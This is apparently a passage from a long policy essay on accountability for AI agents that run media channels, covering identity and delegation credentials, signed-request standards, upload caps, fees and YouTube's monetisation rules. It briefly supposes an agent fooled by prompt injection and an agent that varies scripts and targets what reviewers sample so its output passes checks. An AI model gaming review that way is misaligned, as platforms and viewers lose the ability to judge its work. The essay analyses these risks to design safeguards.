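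South and colleagues argue that an agent's permissions need a formal language that ordinary software can enforce. An instruction such as "publish only fair videos about shipwrecks" is easy to write, but a model has to interpret it, and a prompt injection could change that interpretation. Software can enforce a rule such as "may upload to this channel, may not change the payment details" even when somebody has fooled the agent. They suggest that a model translate the operator's plain instructions into formal rules, which the operator then corrects and approves. For a media channel, this limits what a hijacked agent can access but does little for accuracy, since the rules would still let it upload a false video about a shipwreck.

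The tokens are also only as reliable as the identity check behind them. South and colleagues would allow a link to an email account or to something stronger. A new email address would support a valid signature but wouldn't help an investigator find the person behind it. A platform that wants a responsible operator would have to check the company against a public register and confirm that the person signing has authority to act for it. X sold verification ticks without doing such checks, and the EU fined it over them.

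### Proof that a person exists

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose instead letting people prove that they aren't software. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) quotes a definition in which the credentials let users "demonstrate that they are real people" to online services without disclosing personal information. An issuer first checks the person, in some systems by scanning an iris. The user then sends the platform a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows the credential is valid without revealing whose it is.

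A personhood credential doesn't identify an agent or its operator. It also can't show that a person is doing the posting, because the holder can pass the check and then let an agent take over. It is more useful when combined with delegation. South and colleagues suggest that online spaces meant for people could admit agents that act for a verified person. If each person can hold only one credential, a platform could also stop one operator from appearing to be four hundred people.

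Banning somebody is harder when the platform doesn't know who they are. The proof would have to produce the same pseudonym each time the person returned to YouTube, and a different one on every other service. YouTube could then block the pseudonym without learning the person's name.

| Credential | Main contents | Issuer | Checked by | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system ID | Identifier, documentation, incidents, related agents | Company hosting the model | Any service the agent contacts | Service blocks it; host shuts down the agent |
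| User's ID token | Who the user is | Identity provider | Service | Expires |
| Agent-ID token | Which agent, with its abilities and limits | Identity provider, after the user registers the agent | Service | Expires, or the user removes the registration |
| Delegation token | Permissions, expiry, references to the other two tokens | The user | Service | Expires, or the user withdraws it |
| Personhood credential | Proof that the holder is a person | Organisation that checks people | Service | Depends on the issuer; a service can block a pseudonym |

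### Technical standards in late 2026

The most advanced standard, Web Bot Auth, covers signed web requests. It is a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. A program that visits a website normally gives its name in a line of text that anyone can copy. Under Web Bot Auth, the agent signs each request with a secret key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The website fetches that key to check the signature. The address serves as the agent's name, so the agent can change keys and keep the same name.

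The current draft of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) claims only that a valid signature shows the request came from somebody who holds a key published at a given address. The signature does not show who operates the agent or whether its request is authorised. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another. The draft has no revocation message, so the operator removes a stolen key from the published list, and a website may keep accepting the key until it next fetches the list.

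A bigger limitation for channels is that the working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, puts both programming interfaces and authenticating the user behind an agent out of scope. This excludes YouTube's Data API, which an agent can use to upload videos. The standard would apply more naturally to an agent that clicks through the website in a browser, which X bans. YouTube could still check the same signatures on its programming interface, since they work with any web request, but that would extend the standard beyond its intended use. The group had planned to submit its main specifications for approval by April 2026, but the September draft had not reached that stage.

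Work on permission is less settled. OAuth's designers assumed that a person would be present to consent and that one service would then contact one other. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that agents break both assumptions by acting long after the person has left and passing work along a chain of services. Suppose the Lost Harbours agent hires a dubbing agent from another company and shares its access token. YouTube's log would show the dubbing agent's actions, including its mistakes, as actions by Lost Harbours. The review found no widely deployed token that carries a verifiable record of such a chain.

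Several drafts try to fill this gap:

- *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) adds fields for the agent's model, provider, instance and delegator. Its sample token belongs to an email assistant that may read and draft messages, with no permission to send them, and lasts exactly 24 hours.
- An extension by Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025), *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would have named the agent when the user gave consent. It expired in February 2026.
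- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to record who is acting for whom. It is one person's submission and no working group has adopted it.
- Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommend ways to apply existing standards instead of inventing new ones. The authors work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, and an IETF working group has since taken the draft over.

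The last of these has the best prospects, because its backers could put it into products and it asks developers to learn the least.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still deciding what to build. In February, its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked for views on a possible demonstration of existing identity standards applied to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference session about the planned project. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page ("SI", for "super intelligence", replaces the earlier paper's "AI") summarises the comments but contains no standard. The project is aimed at businesses whose agents do tasks such as deploying code, so even a finished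 demonstration would need adapting for a YouTube channel.

No major media platform appears to have adopted any of these credentials for automated channels. The public implementations of signed requests that Meunier and Major list are mostly tools for programmers and web servers. YouTube uses ordinary OAuth for uploads, so it can identify which registered program has access to which account, but that program could be an agent or a simple scheduling tool. X comes closest to establishing accountability, because it requires bots to name their operators and reserves the right to audit developers once a year. But the operator types the name into a profile, and no signed credential verifies it.

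Help Net Security reports that Reddit is considering several ways to confirm that a person is behind a suspicious account, including passkeys, which unlock an account with a device, and outside services that check biometrics or government documents. A passkey is the least intrusive of these but proves little, because somebody can unlock the device and then hand the session to an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded in a November update that it was too early to tell whether agent identity schemes would work at scale, and it is still too early to tell for media channels.

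### Following one upload

YouTube could combine these parts into a working system. Before Lost Harbours publishes anything, YouTube checks the company's registration and the identity of Maeve, the director who opens the account. Maeve registers the agent and receives an identifier for it. She then signs a delegation token that lets the agent upload videos to one channel and edit their titles for the next 24 hours. The token doesn't let it answer comments, open accounts or access the payment details. Software outside the agent renews the token each morning unless somebody has pressed stop.

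When the shipwreck video is ready, the agent sends it with the tokens and signs the request with its own key. YouTube checks that the signatures match, that the tokens haven't expired or been withdrawn, and that they cover this channel. *AI Identity* describes how the operator can make theft harder by keeping the tokens in a separate vault and giving the agent only a reference to them. A stranger who tricks the agent then can't get it to reveal a token.

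YouTube accepts the video and records its hash, the time, the agent's identifier and the delegation the agent relied on. The operator's log has the same identifier next to the script and sources. Viewers see "Run by software for Lost Harbours Ltd" beside the channel's name. YouTube takes the company's name from the verified account.

Two weeks later, a diver complains that a video falsely accuses him of looting the wreck. YouTube finds the agent's identifier in its log and sends the complaint to Maeve. She discovers from her own records that the agent misread a newspaper article and used it in three other videos. She withdraws the delegation, and YouTube rejects the agent's next upload.

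Videos already in the channel's schedule would still go public unless YouTube checked the delegation again before publishing them. How long the token lasts would also matter if YouTube checked only the expiry date and ignored withdrawals. A 24-hour token could then let a channel with two videos a day publish two more after Maeve had tried to stop it, and a network with 3,000 items a week could publish about 430.

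None of these checks shows what happened before the upload. Maeve could replace the model without updating the agent's description, or a person could make a video and send it with the agent's key. In either case, YouTube would still know which company was responsible for the video.

### Operators who stay outside

Someone who wants to hide can skip enrolment and have the agent upload through a browser, so that YouTube receives a request that looks like a person's. Meunier and Major are firm that no one can tell from an unsigned request whether its sender is automated or trying to avoid identification, because most web requests are unsigned. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains why this is hard to fix. A service that deals only with agents can demand an ID from everyone, but one that also deals with people and ordinary programs, as YouTube does, can't easily do so.

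Chan and colleagues would let agents without IDs use services but limit how fast anyone without an ID can use them. The limit would hardly affect a person who uploads twice a week, but it would give a high-volume operator a reason to get IDs for its agents. An operator could still stay under the limit by spreading uploads across many accounts, so YouTube would still need ways to detect accounts run by the same operator.

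Lending is a different problem because the credentials are genuine. An operator could pay a student $50 to open a verified account and hand over the login. At YouTube's illustrative rate of 77 cents per thousand views, the channel would need about 65,000 views to recover the fee. Davis's history channels would earn that back within an hour or so, but a network of 400 channels would need $20,000 up front, and many of its channels might never reach 65,000 views. Verification would therefore be better at discouraging networks of hundreds of channels with small audiences than at stopping one popular channel.

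Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could do lasting damage to its reputation. Some will lend anyway. Actors agreed to show their faces and present political scripts under false identities for $26 a video. A personhood credential could make lending more tempting, since it is designed to stop anyone connecting what happens on YouTube with the lender's life elsewhere. A student who lent one would lose only the chance to use YouTube. Platforms could make account holders responsible for whatever an agent posts, but the people who rent out their names would often be poor or young, and the operator who paid them could still find another lender.

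Open-weight models make it harder to verify which model an agent uses, but a person can still take responsibility for the agent. If Lost Harbours runs such a model on its own computer, no hosting company can issue an ID or shut the agent down. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. The service could confirm that the same key signed two uploads, but the platform would have to take the operator's word for which model made them, because the platform never sees the weights. Delegation avoids this problem because Maeve can register and authorise an agent whatever model it uses. For a viewer with a complaint, being able to hold Maeve responsible is much more important than whether the platform knows her model's version number.

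### Publishers who need to hide

The Venezuelan journalists who used AI newsreaders to avoid arrest could not safely sign a delegation in their own names. Even if YouTube kept the names private, somebody could steal its database, or a government could demand it. Chan and colleagues raise both dangers. They add that the times and details of an agent's activity can help identify its user even when the ID contains no name. If a channel always goes quiet during a particular newspaper's staff meetings, for example, that may suggest its user works there.

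Another organisation, such as a press freedom group abroad, could vouch for the publisher. It would check the journalists, run the account and sign the agent's delegation. YouTube would then have a responsible contact who could correct errors, and viewers would see the organisation's name. South and colleagues describe *verifiable credentials*, which are signed statements from which the holder can reveal only selected facts. A journalist could use one to prove membership of the organisation without giving a name. The organisation would still have to protect its records, and it might refuse people whose politics it disliked.

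A personhood credential would be safer for someone with no such organisation behind them, as long as they trusted the issuer. It would be less useful to anyone the channel had wronged, who could learn that a person was responsible but not how to reach that person. A platform could reduce this problem by forwarding complaints to an anonymous account and removing the video if nobody replied. But a government's supporters could then flood the account with complaints, so someone at the platform would have to read the complaints before removing anything.

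### Voluntary, for payment or for posting

Platforms or lawmakers could apply identifiers in three ways.

| Rule | Whom it would reach | Who could avoid it | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Operators who want to be recognised | Anyone | Small |
| Required for payment | Operators paid by the platform | Political campaigns; channels funded by donations or outside sponsors | Small, because the platform already has payment details |
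| Required for automated posting | In principle, every operator | Operators who pose as people or borrow accounts | Large, because people may have to prove they aren't software |

A voluntary identifier needs to benefit the operator, since viewers may avoid a channel once they know software runs it. HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections, is an encouraging precedent. Chan and colleagues point out that it became normal without central enforcement, largely because browsers and search engines pushed websites to adopt it. YouTube could offer identified agents faster help when something goes wrong. But the operators who enrolled would mostly be those who cause the least trouble.

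Requiring identification for payment applies to people with a stronger reason to evade it, but it takes away little privacy they haven't already given up. The platform already has a record of where the money goes, and would add the agent and its permissions to it. This would cover Davis's business but not Beatline Sports, which relies on donations, or the false-news operation in Bangladesh, if its aim was political.

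A rule for all automated posting would cover those too, but the platform would first have to identify the automated posts. If a platform had 10 million human uploaders and its detector wrongly suspected 1% of them, 100,000 people would have to prove they were human or lose their accounts. Some would have no suitable documents, and others would have good reasons not to show them. The check also wouldn't catch the student who rented out an account, because the student could prove they were human.

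Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments over a universal requirement, and would start where agents handle large sums of money or contact people. A channel with a million viewers probably belongs in that group, and an audience threshold would be a sensible way to include it. If YouTube asked for identification only when a suspected automated channel passed 100,000 views a month, it would exclude most of the channels that few people watch, and a person could review each of the others before YouTube demanded documents. However, false stories sometimes spread from tiny channels, and an operator could split an audience across several channels to stay under the threshold.

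Privacy advocates could object that identifiers, once common, will spread to other uses. An ID that follows an agent across websites works much like a tracking cookie, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could rank users by their agents' records and unfairly refuse some of them service. Separate identifiers for YouTube, X and Spotify would prevent most of this tracking. They would also make it harder to connect the accounts in a fraudulent network, so an investigator would have to ask the identity provider to link them, preferably with a court order. That delay seems worth accepting for ordinary channels, because a single identifier would expose every honest operator to tracking in order to speed up a few investigations.

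Whoever issues the credentials also gains power over who can publish. If YouTube accepted only Google's identity tokens, an operator suspended by Google could lose both the channel and a way to identify itself elsewhere. Chan and colleagues warn that operators who run their own models could be locked out or forced to use a large company's service. Two people wrote the Web Bot Auth draft, one from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and one from Google, which owns YouTube.

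The draft avoids a central issuer by letting anyone with a web address publish a key, and the IETF's charter for the group includes instructions to avoid bottlenecks and consider the effects on the web's openness. But because anyone can publish a key, a key can't establish who is responsible for an agent. Somebody has to check the operator, and the risk of a bottleneck is greatest when only one company is allowed to do it. Platforms could accept checks from banks, national identity schemes and press organisations, and let operators appeal when one of them refuses. Dishonest operators would look for whichever of these was most careless. Browser makers face the same problem with the companies that certify websites, and they drop those that repeatedly fail to do their checks.

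## Limiting how much an agent can publish

Once YouTube knows that Lost Harbours Ltd runs four channels, it can limit the company's total uploads across them. Platforms rarely do this. Most of their limits apply either to a single account or to the combined activity of all accounts that use the same *developer key*, the credential that identifies a registered program.

Whether a publishing limit applies to an account, an operator or a developer key can matter more than the number of videos it allows. If each account is limited to ten videos a day, an operator with 400 accounts can publish 4,000 a day. If the limit applies to the operator, the same operator can publish only ten. If it applies to a developer key, it could block hundreds of unrelated schoolteachers who use the same scheduling tool.

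Platforms can also limit new accounts, the number of items that earn money, or how widely the recommendation system spreads an item. YouTube could leave all of an operator's videos up but recommend only ten a day, and people could still find the others by searching. Limits on API calls mainly protect the platform's servers. TikTok allows each user six posting requests a minute, or 8,640 a day, so its cap of about 15 posts a day restricts publishing far more.

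### Current limits

YouTube made bulk uploading by software much easier in December 2025. Each registered program gets 10,000 units of quota a day by default. An upload previously used about 1,600 units, which limited a program to six uploads a day. YouTube reduced this to about 100 units, and since June 2026 uploads have had a separate allowance of 100 a day. A developer who wants more must pass an audit.

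YouTube also limits how many videos each channel can upload per day, counting uploads from computers, phones and programs together. It doesn't publish the number, but it allows more uploads from channels with an established history or a verified identity. It requires operators to verify a phone number before they can add more channels to an account.

TikTok's *Content Sharing Guidelines* restrict who can automate posting. TikTok rejects tools that only upload to accounts managed by the developer or their team, which would rule out most agents that people build to run their own channels. An approved tool has to show the user a preview and get their consent before it sends anything. This adds a review step before each post, although TikTok may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent consented.

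Instagram has twice raised its daily limit on posts published through its API. The limit was 25 in 2021 (Meta's *Introducing Instagram Content Publishing API*) and 50 in 2023 (Meta's *Introducing new features and expanded user types*). It is now 100, according to Meta's *Content Publishing*, though one section of that page still gives 50.

Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day* reported in May 2026 that X had cut the daily limit from 2,400 posts to 50 for accounts that don't pay for a blue tick. X counts posts by programs towards this limit. Czuryszkiewicz (2026), who writes for a company that sells a posting tool, found three different limits in X's developer documentation on the same day. One of them, 300 requests every three hours, works out at 2,400 a day, so it may be left over from the old rule.

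| Platform | Limit | Applies to | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 100 uploads a day by default | A registered program | 1 June 2026 |
| YouTube | Number not published | A channel | Undated |
| TikTok | About 15 posts a day | An account, across all posting tools | Undated |
| Instagram | 100 posts in 24 hours | An account's posts through the API | 30 June 2026 |
| X | 50 posts and 200 replies a day | An account without a paid tick | May 2026 |

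Only YouTube's limit on software programs counts total output across accounts. An operator can avoid it by uploading through the website, where only each channel's own limit applies.

### Caps per show and per operator

Inception Point AI published 3,000 episodes a week across more than 10,000 active shows, by Quartz's count. A cap of one episode a day per show might have delayed episodes of a few shows on a busy news day, but it would hardly have changed the total. Even with only 5,000 shows, the cap would have allowed 35,000 episodes a week, nearly 12 times what the company published.

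The same cap would have cut Daily News Network's output by about 96%, from 11,000 episodes a day to 400, because the network published through only some 400 shows. It could have returned to 11,000 by opening another 10,600 shows, so a cap per show also needs a limit on new shows. If an operator could open only ten a month, launching 5,000 would take almost 42 years.

A cap on the operator's total output avoids this problem. A limit of 20 episodes a day across all its shows would have cut Inception Point AI's weekly output from 3,000 episodes to 140. One employee could have listened to each day's episodes in about three and a half hours.

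In podcasting, the company that hosts the shows is probably best placed to apply such a cap. Podnews attributed the low break-even point of Inception Point AI's shows to advertising from the podcast host Spreaker. A company that pays shows for advertising knows who receives the money, so it can link the thousands of shows that appeared separate to a listener browsing a directory.

The operator could still divide its output among several identities, so the cap's effectiveness depends on the platform's identity checks. Under a cap of 140 episodes a week, publishing 3,000 would take 22 operators, so the operator would need 21 other people to lend their names. At $50 each, this would cost $1,050, about a third of what the network spent on production in one week.

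A cap can also make the average item worse. In the earlier example, an agent that picked one draft out of a hundred chose an invented story 63% of the time, while an agent that published all hundred would release one invented story on average. Limiting the agent to one draft would therefore cut its output by 99% but reduce the number of invented stories it published by only 37%. A cap is much better at reducing clutter than at reducing false stories, unless the operator uses the smaller volume to check every item.

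### What happened when arXiv set a cap

The best available measurement comes from arXiv, a server where researchers post scientific papers, usually before journal review, and volunteer moderators screen them. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

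In October, the first month under the cap, submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so submissions per day rose by only about 1%. Submissions had grown by an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed growth slightly or had no effect. Conference deadlines and holidays also affect the monthly totals, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

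The total is also the wrong figure for judging the cap, because it would rise if more people sent one paper each, even if nobody exceeded the limit. If arXiv made no exceptions, at least 21,076 different people submitted papers in October. The number of papers per submitter, the share that moderators reject and the number of support tickets would be more informative.

telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy, expects large collaborations to avoid the cap by taking turns to submit, because it doesn't count a paper against every author. Counting all the authors would close that gap but create an unfair result for students, who couldn't submit their own work if a supervisor had already used up the month's allowance. A platform would face the same choice with videos that several channels make together.

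Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's limit ties the pace of science to its volunteers' available hours. Researchers who use AI can now get from a question to a result in days, and rejected papers count towards their limit of two. The objection is strong for research, where a good third paper may have to wait a month, but weaker for a podcast network, where listeners lose little if a 21st celebrity biography comes out a day later. Counting rejected episodes towards the network's limit would also give operators a reason to check episodes before submitting them.

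### Fees and deposits

X already charges developers 1.5 cents for each post a program creates, or 20 cents if the post contains a link. Onizuka (2026) reported the 20-cent price in October in *Vous voulez publier automatiquement un lien sur X ?*. This pay-per-use system became the default for new developers on 6 February, according to OpenTweet, a scheduling service. X's *Rate limits* treats billing and limits separately, so paying doesn't buy a higher posting rate. No one seems to have publicly measured whether the charges have reduced spam.

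The effect of a fee depends on how much an item costs to make and how much it earns. The table compares Inception Point AI's episodes, which cost $1 each to make, with Beatline Sports' episodes, which cost 5 cents. Both are assumed to earn 5 cents per listener, a rate implied by Inception Point AI's figures.

| Fee per episode | Listeners needed to break even at $1 an episode | Listeners needed at 5 cents an episode | Weekly fees on 3,000 episodes |
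|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1 | $0 |
| 1.5 cents | 21 | 2 | $45 |
| 10 cents | 22 | 3 | $300 |
| 20 cents | 24 | 5 | $600 |
| $1 | 40 | 21 | $3,000 |
| $5 | 120 | 101 | $15,000 |

Inception Point AI averaged 69 downloads per episode, so a 10-cent fee would have made little difference. Leaving wages aside, the average episode would have stayed profitable until the fee reached $2.45. Beatline averages fewer than three downloads, and at the same advertising rate a 10-cent fee would turn its small profit into a loss. In the Lost Harbours example, 100 YouTube videos with a single hit made $65, so a fee of 65 cents per video would wipe out the profit.

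Small fees therefore discourage the cheapest bulk publishing, but they also screen out items with small audiences, whatever their quality. At YouTube's illustrative rate, the invented cover-up with 6,000 views would earn about $4.60, easily covering a $1 fee. The survivor's letters, which the historian rated highest, would earn about $1.15 and barely cover it. A local pollen forecast with 30 listeners would earn too little to cover the fee and would have to close.

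X's pricing also rewards heavy use. A developer who spends at least $1,000 in a billing cycle gets 20% back as credit for AI models from X's sister company xAI, and could use them to write more posts. A charge meant to discourage bulk publishing should rise with volume, perhaps after a free allowance that covers hobbyists. X's higher price for links also discourages posts that send readers to other sites, so it may not be meant only to reduce spam.

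A refundable deposit would cost careful operators less. Suppose a platform took $1 per episode and returned it after 30 days unless it had upheld a complaint about the episode. At 10% annual interest, an operator who always got the money back would lose less than a cent per episode. One who forfeited the deposit on every tenth episode would lose an average of about 11 cents per episode. A network with 3,000 episodes a week would have nearly $13,000 on deposit at any time, which might deter some operators from starting.

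However, a deposit works only if somebody notices the faults. Hardly anyone will complain about an episode with three listeners, and a dull episode breaks no rules, so most bulk publishers would get their money back. The platform would also profit from upholding complaints if it kept the forfeited deposits. It would be better to spend them on random checks and let an outside body hear appeals.

### Newsrooms, weather services and translators

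Some publishers have good reasons to post a lot. X allows automated news, weather reports and earthquake alerts, and separate accounts for different cities if their content differs. But its fees apply to these too, so a newsroom whose software posts 100 links a day would pay $7,300 a year. A national newspaper could afford that more easily than the student newspaper whose reporting Daily News Network appeared to copy.

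Daily caps are a particular problem for emergency services. A weather service might post ten times on a calm day and 300 times during a hurricane, when people most need the posts. X also divides its daily limit into half-hourly ones, which could delay urgent warnings posted in quick succession by an account without a paid tick. A monthly allowance of 1,500 posts would allow the same average as a daily cap of 50, but the service could still post 300 times during a hurricane.

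Translation also multiplies the count. Wu's 52 videos became roughly 750 versions in six weeks, or about 18 a day. If Wu uploaded each version to TikTok separately, the channel would exceed the usual limit of 15 a day while making only about nine new videos a week. Instagram counts a set of up to ten pictures as one post, and a platform could likewise count all translations of a video as one post. The platform would have to compare the versions occasionally, since an operator could pass off unrelated videos as translations.

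For newsrooms, a platform could base the cap on the number of people who approve items. If each named editor could approve 20 items a day, a newsroom with 15 editors could publish 300 a day. Inception Point AI, with four content staff, could have published 80. An operator might invent editors, so the platform could ask a few of the named editors about items they had supposedly approved. It could keep editors' names confidential to protect journalists in dangerous places.

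### Limits that loosen with good conduct

New operators could start with a low limit and earn a higher one. YouTube's channel limits partly work this way, since a channel can qualify for more uploads through its history and has to keep following the rules. Other platforms raise limits for reasons that have little to do with conduct. X's 50-post limit doesn't apply to accounts with a paid tick. Threads, Meta's text-based network, multiplies an account's allowance of API calls by the number of times people have seen its posts in the past day, although it limits every profile to 250 posts. An agent that drew many views with an invented story would therefore get a larger allowance of calls.

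A better system would require evidence from random checks, because an operator may have a clean record only because nobody reviewed its output. A platform might let a new operator publish two automated videos a day, then raise the limit to 20 after three months if reviewers found no serious faults in a sample. A network that wanted to publish 3,000 a week would have to pass a larger check every three months. By the earlier estimate, reviewing 300 episodes costs about $1,060, or less than 3 cents for each episode such a network publishes in that time, so a small fee could pay for the review.

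The record should belong to the verified operator, so that nobody can get a good record by buying an old channel. YouTube already requires developers who use its API to report when their company changes hands, and it could require the same of channel owners. An operator who switches to a new model should return to a lower limit until reviewers have checked a new sample, though the platform would often have to rely on the operator to report the switch.

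An operator could still behave well for six months and then use the higher limit to spread false stories before an election. The platform could reduce the damage by raising limits in small steps and reviewing sudden changes of subject, such as a shipwreck channel that starts covering politics. The operator would also lose six months' work when the platform found out, whereas an operator who could open a new account with a full allowance would lose almost nothing.

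## Deciding which automated channels may earn money

Taking away a channel's right to earn money on a platform is called *demonetisation*. The channel's videos may stay up, but demonetisation can end the operator's business, whereas a publishing limit reduces its output. In the Lost Harbours example, 100 videos cost $20 to make and brought in about $85. If YouTube stopped paying, the operator would lose $20 on the same videos, and making more would increase the loss.

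Demonetisation restricts speech much less than removal does. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* notes that videos barred from earning can remain on YouTube if they follow its Community Guidelines, the rules on what anyone may post. A platform can therefore set standards for payment that would be intolerable as rules about speech. For example, one of YouTube's current categories is "unsatisfying or off-putting", which is a fairly ordinary reason not to pay for a video but would be an alarming reason to delete it.

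Payment rules also apply to a whole channel. Matt Halprin, YouTube's vice president of trust and safety, said in an interview covered by Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content* that YouTube assesses a channel's overall content and behaviour, regardless of how many times viewers have flagged a video. If YouTube deleted only the one hit among Lost Harbours' 100 videos, the agent could make another hundred for $20. If it demonetised the channel instead, the operator would lose the income from every video and would have to qualify for payment again with a new channel. YouTube forbids opening new channels to get around a suspension, and it may withhold unpaid earnings.

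Tying review to payment also keeps the number of channels YouTube has to check manageable. People upload more than 20 million videos a day, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026), but reviewers need to look only at channels that earn money or have applied to do so.

### How YouTube's rule changed

Creators earn a share of YouTube's income through the YouTube Partner Program, which has long excluded repetitive channels. On 15 July 2025, YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" policy "inauthentic content" and specified that the policy covers mass-produced videos. YouTube called this a minor update. Rene Ritchie, who explains YouTube's policies to creators, said in a video quoted by Michigan Public (2025) that viewers often consider such content spam.

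"Inauthentic" was a poor name, because a creator could easily take it to mean "made with AI". Halprin later conceded that the term hadn't been much use to creators, and in July 2026 YouTube split the policy into three categories:

- *Generic or repetitive content* looks as if it came from a template, or feels repetitive after several videos in a row.
- *Unsatisfying or off-putting content* relies on emotional manipulation, shock or deception to get views. One example is a series that keeps putting animals in exaggerated distress.
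- *AI personas related to sensitive topics* are synthetic people who deliver information on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics.

In June 2026, YouTube's help page still told creators that their videos could earn money if the average viewer could clearly tell them apart. By late August, the published test had changed, and YouTube also expected each video to "deliver creative, educational, or other value". YouTube says it was only clarifying its rules. A spokesperson told Tubefilter, "This is not a new policy", and Halprin said there was "no change in our underlying policy at all". Reviewers may already have been deciding cases this way, but outsiders can't see how they decide.

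The June page didn't mention AI personas. An operator whose AI doctor discussed a different illness in every video could have read it carefully and concluded that the channel qualified.

### Four channels under the current rule

YouTube would almost certainly not let a channel earn money from slideshows that each have a synthetic voice reading ten facts about a different country over stock pictures. Its examples of barred content include image slideshows with little narrative and AI-made videos built from generic templates.

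YouTube could also delete the slideshow channel instead of only ending its payments. YouTube's *Spam Policy* forbids using AI to produce large numbers of similar videos, and the penalty can be termination. Its example is a set of channels that read out AI-written scripts over the same music and repetitive AI pictures. YouTube doesn't publish how many videos, or how much similarity, would lead it to delete a channel rather than stop paying it.

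Adavia Davis's six-hour history documentaries, which people play while falling asleep, are harder to judge. If each covers a different subject and tells a coherent story, they should pass. But a reviewer would need 30 hours to watch five, so they are more likely to check the titles and sample a few minutes. The reviewer and the sleeping viewers could both miss repetition in the fourth hour. YouTube also expects creators to make videos for people's enjoyment or education, not solely to get views. Helping people sleep is a real benefit, but Davis's remark to Fortune about tricking watch time would not help his case.

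Suppose the Lost Harbours agent compares each new script with the previous fifty and rewrites it if it shares a structure with any of them. The agent also varies the narrator, the opening and the pictures. The channel would then satisfy the requirement for variety, and well-researched scripts could satisfy the requirement for value. YouTube also asks for the creator's "original, authentic insights or perspective", and an operator who typed only "increase watch time" has hardly supplied any. But a reviewer sees the videos and not the instruction, so the agent's work could pass as the operator's.

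YouTube seems content with that result. According to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026), Halprin said AI can help people make more high-quality videos and that YouTube wants those in the programme. If the rule exists to spare viewers dull videos, an agent that makes interesting ones has a good claim to payment. But the rule doesn't require anyone to approve the videos, and it protects only weakly against false ones. The off-putting category rules out deceptive stories, such as fake celebrity deaths and disasters. A reviewer would have to know that particular ship's history, though, to catch an invented mutiny.

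An agent could also concentrate its effort where reviewers look. YouTube tells creators that reviewers may focus on a channel's main theme, its newest and most-viewed videos, and those with the most watch time. On a channel with 5,000 videos, human reviewers might never check most of the others.

The fourth channel belongs to a retired sailor who draws knots and explains them but never appears on camera. The rule doesn't require creators to show their face, and each video teaches a different knot. However, the videos all have the same layout and opening, so a hurried reviewer could mistake them for template work. Showing a face helps most when a creator uses other people's footage, because YouTube accepts it if the creator is visible or explains what they added. YouTube may also stop paying a channel if it can't clearly tell that the creator made the content. The sailor could therefore have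 more trouble than an agent that has learned to vary its videos. In June, Constantin reported complaints from creators who stay off camera that YouTube's crackdown was penalising them.

### Synthetic presenters on sensitive topics

Of the three categories, only the persona category depends on the use of AI. YouTube's examples include an AI doctor who gives diagnoses and AI podcast hosts who offer investment tips. A stricter rule is sensible here because bad medical advice can injure people even when the videos are varied and well made.

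It is less clear whether the rule covers Nora, the synthetic newsreader on the hypothetical channel Harbour News. Nora delivers information about politics, which would count under the rule's opening definition. But YouTube then describes personas that pose as human experts and give advice, and Nora does neither. YouTube mentions no exemption for personas labelled as AI. On a strict reading, the Venezuelan journalists who used AI newsreaders to avoid arrest could not earn money from their reports on YouTube.

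The category also excludes real people who read AI-written scripts, such as the paid actors who posed as independent political commentators. YouTube used its spam rules against those channels.

### The 16 channels that disappeared in January

The best-known action against AI-made channels also mainly removed them rather than demonetising them. In January 2026, Kapwing checked its list of the 100 AI slop channels with the most subscribers and found that 16 had disappeared or lost all their videos. The 16 channels had 4.72 billion views and 35 million subscribers between them, and Kapwing estimated their combined income at $9.79 million a year, according to Net Influencer.

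Only 11 of the 16 channels were gone completely, though some reports describe all 16 as terminated. The other five still existed but had no videos, possibly because their owners had deleted them. The counts vary slightly, perhaps because people checked on different days. Tubefilter (2026) reported at least 18 channels deleted or hidden, including one with more than 1.2 billion views for videos based on the cartoon *Dragon Ball*.

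The income estimate is probably too high. Even if all 4.72 billion views had come in a single year, $9.79 million would be about $2.07 per thousand views, nearly three times the 77 cents in YouTube's example. At 77 cents, the channels would have earned about $3.6 million in total. YouTube may also have stopped paying some of them before they disappeared, which a public view count wouldn't show.

Asked about the channels, a spokesperson pointed to YouTube's spam rules, telling Yahoo Finance that it doesn't allow "spam, scams, or other deceptive practices", as quoted in *YouTube responds after deleting popular “AI slop” channels with millions of subscribers*. This general statement doesn't give a reason for each channel, but it refers to spam rules rather than payment rules, so the 16 channels aren't evidence of how well the payment rules work. A better example of demonetisation is YouTube's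 decision to stop paying several channels that published AI-made film trailers. Hutchinson (2026) describes this decision in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, citing a report in Deadline.

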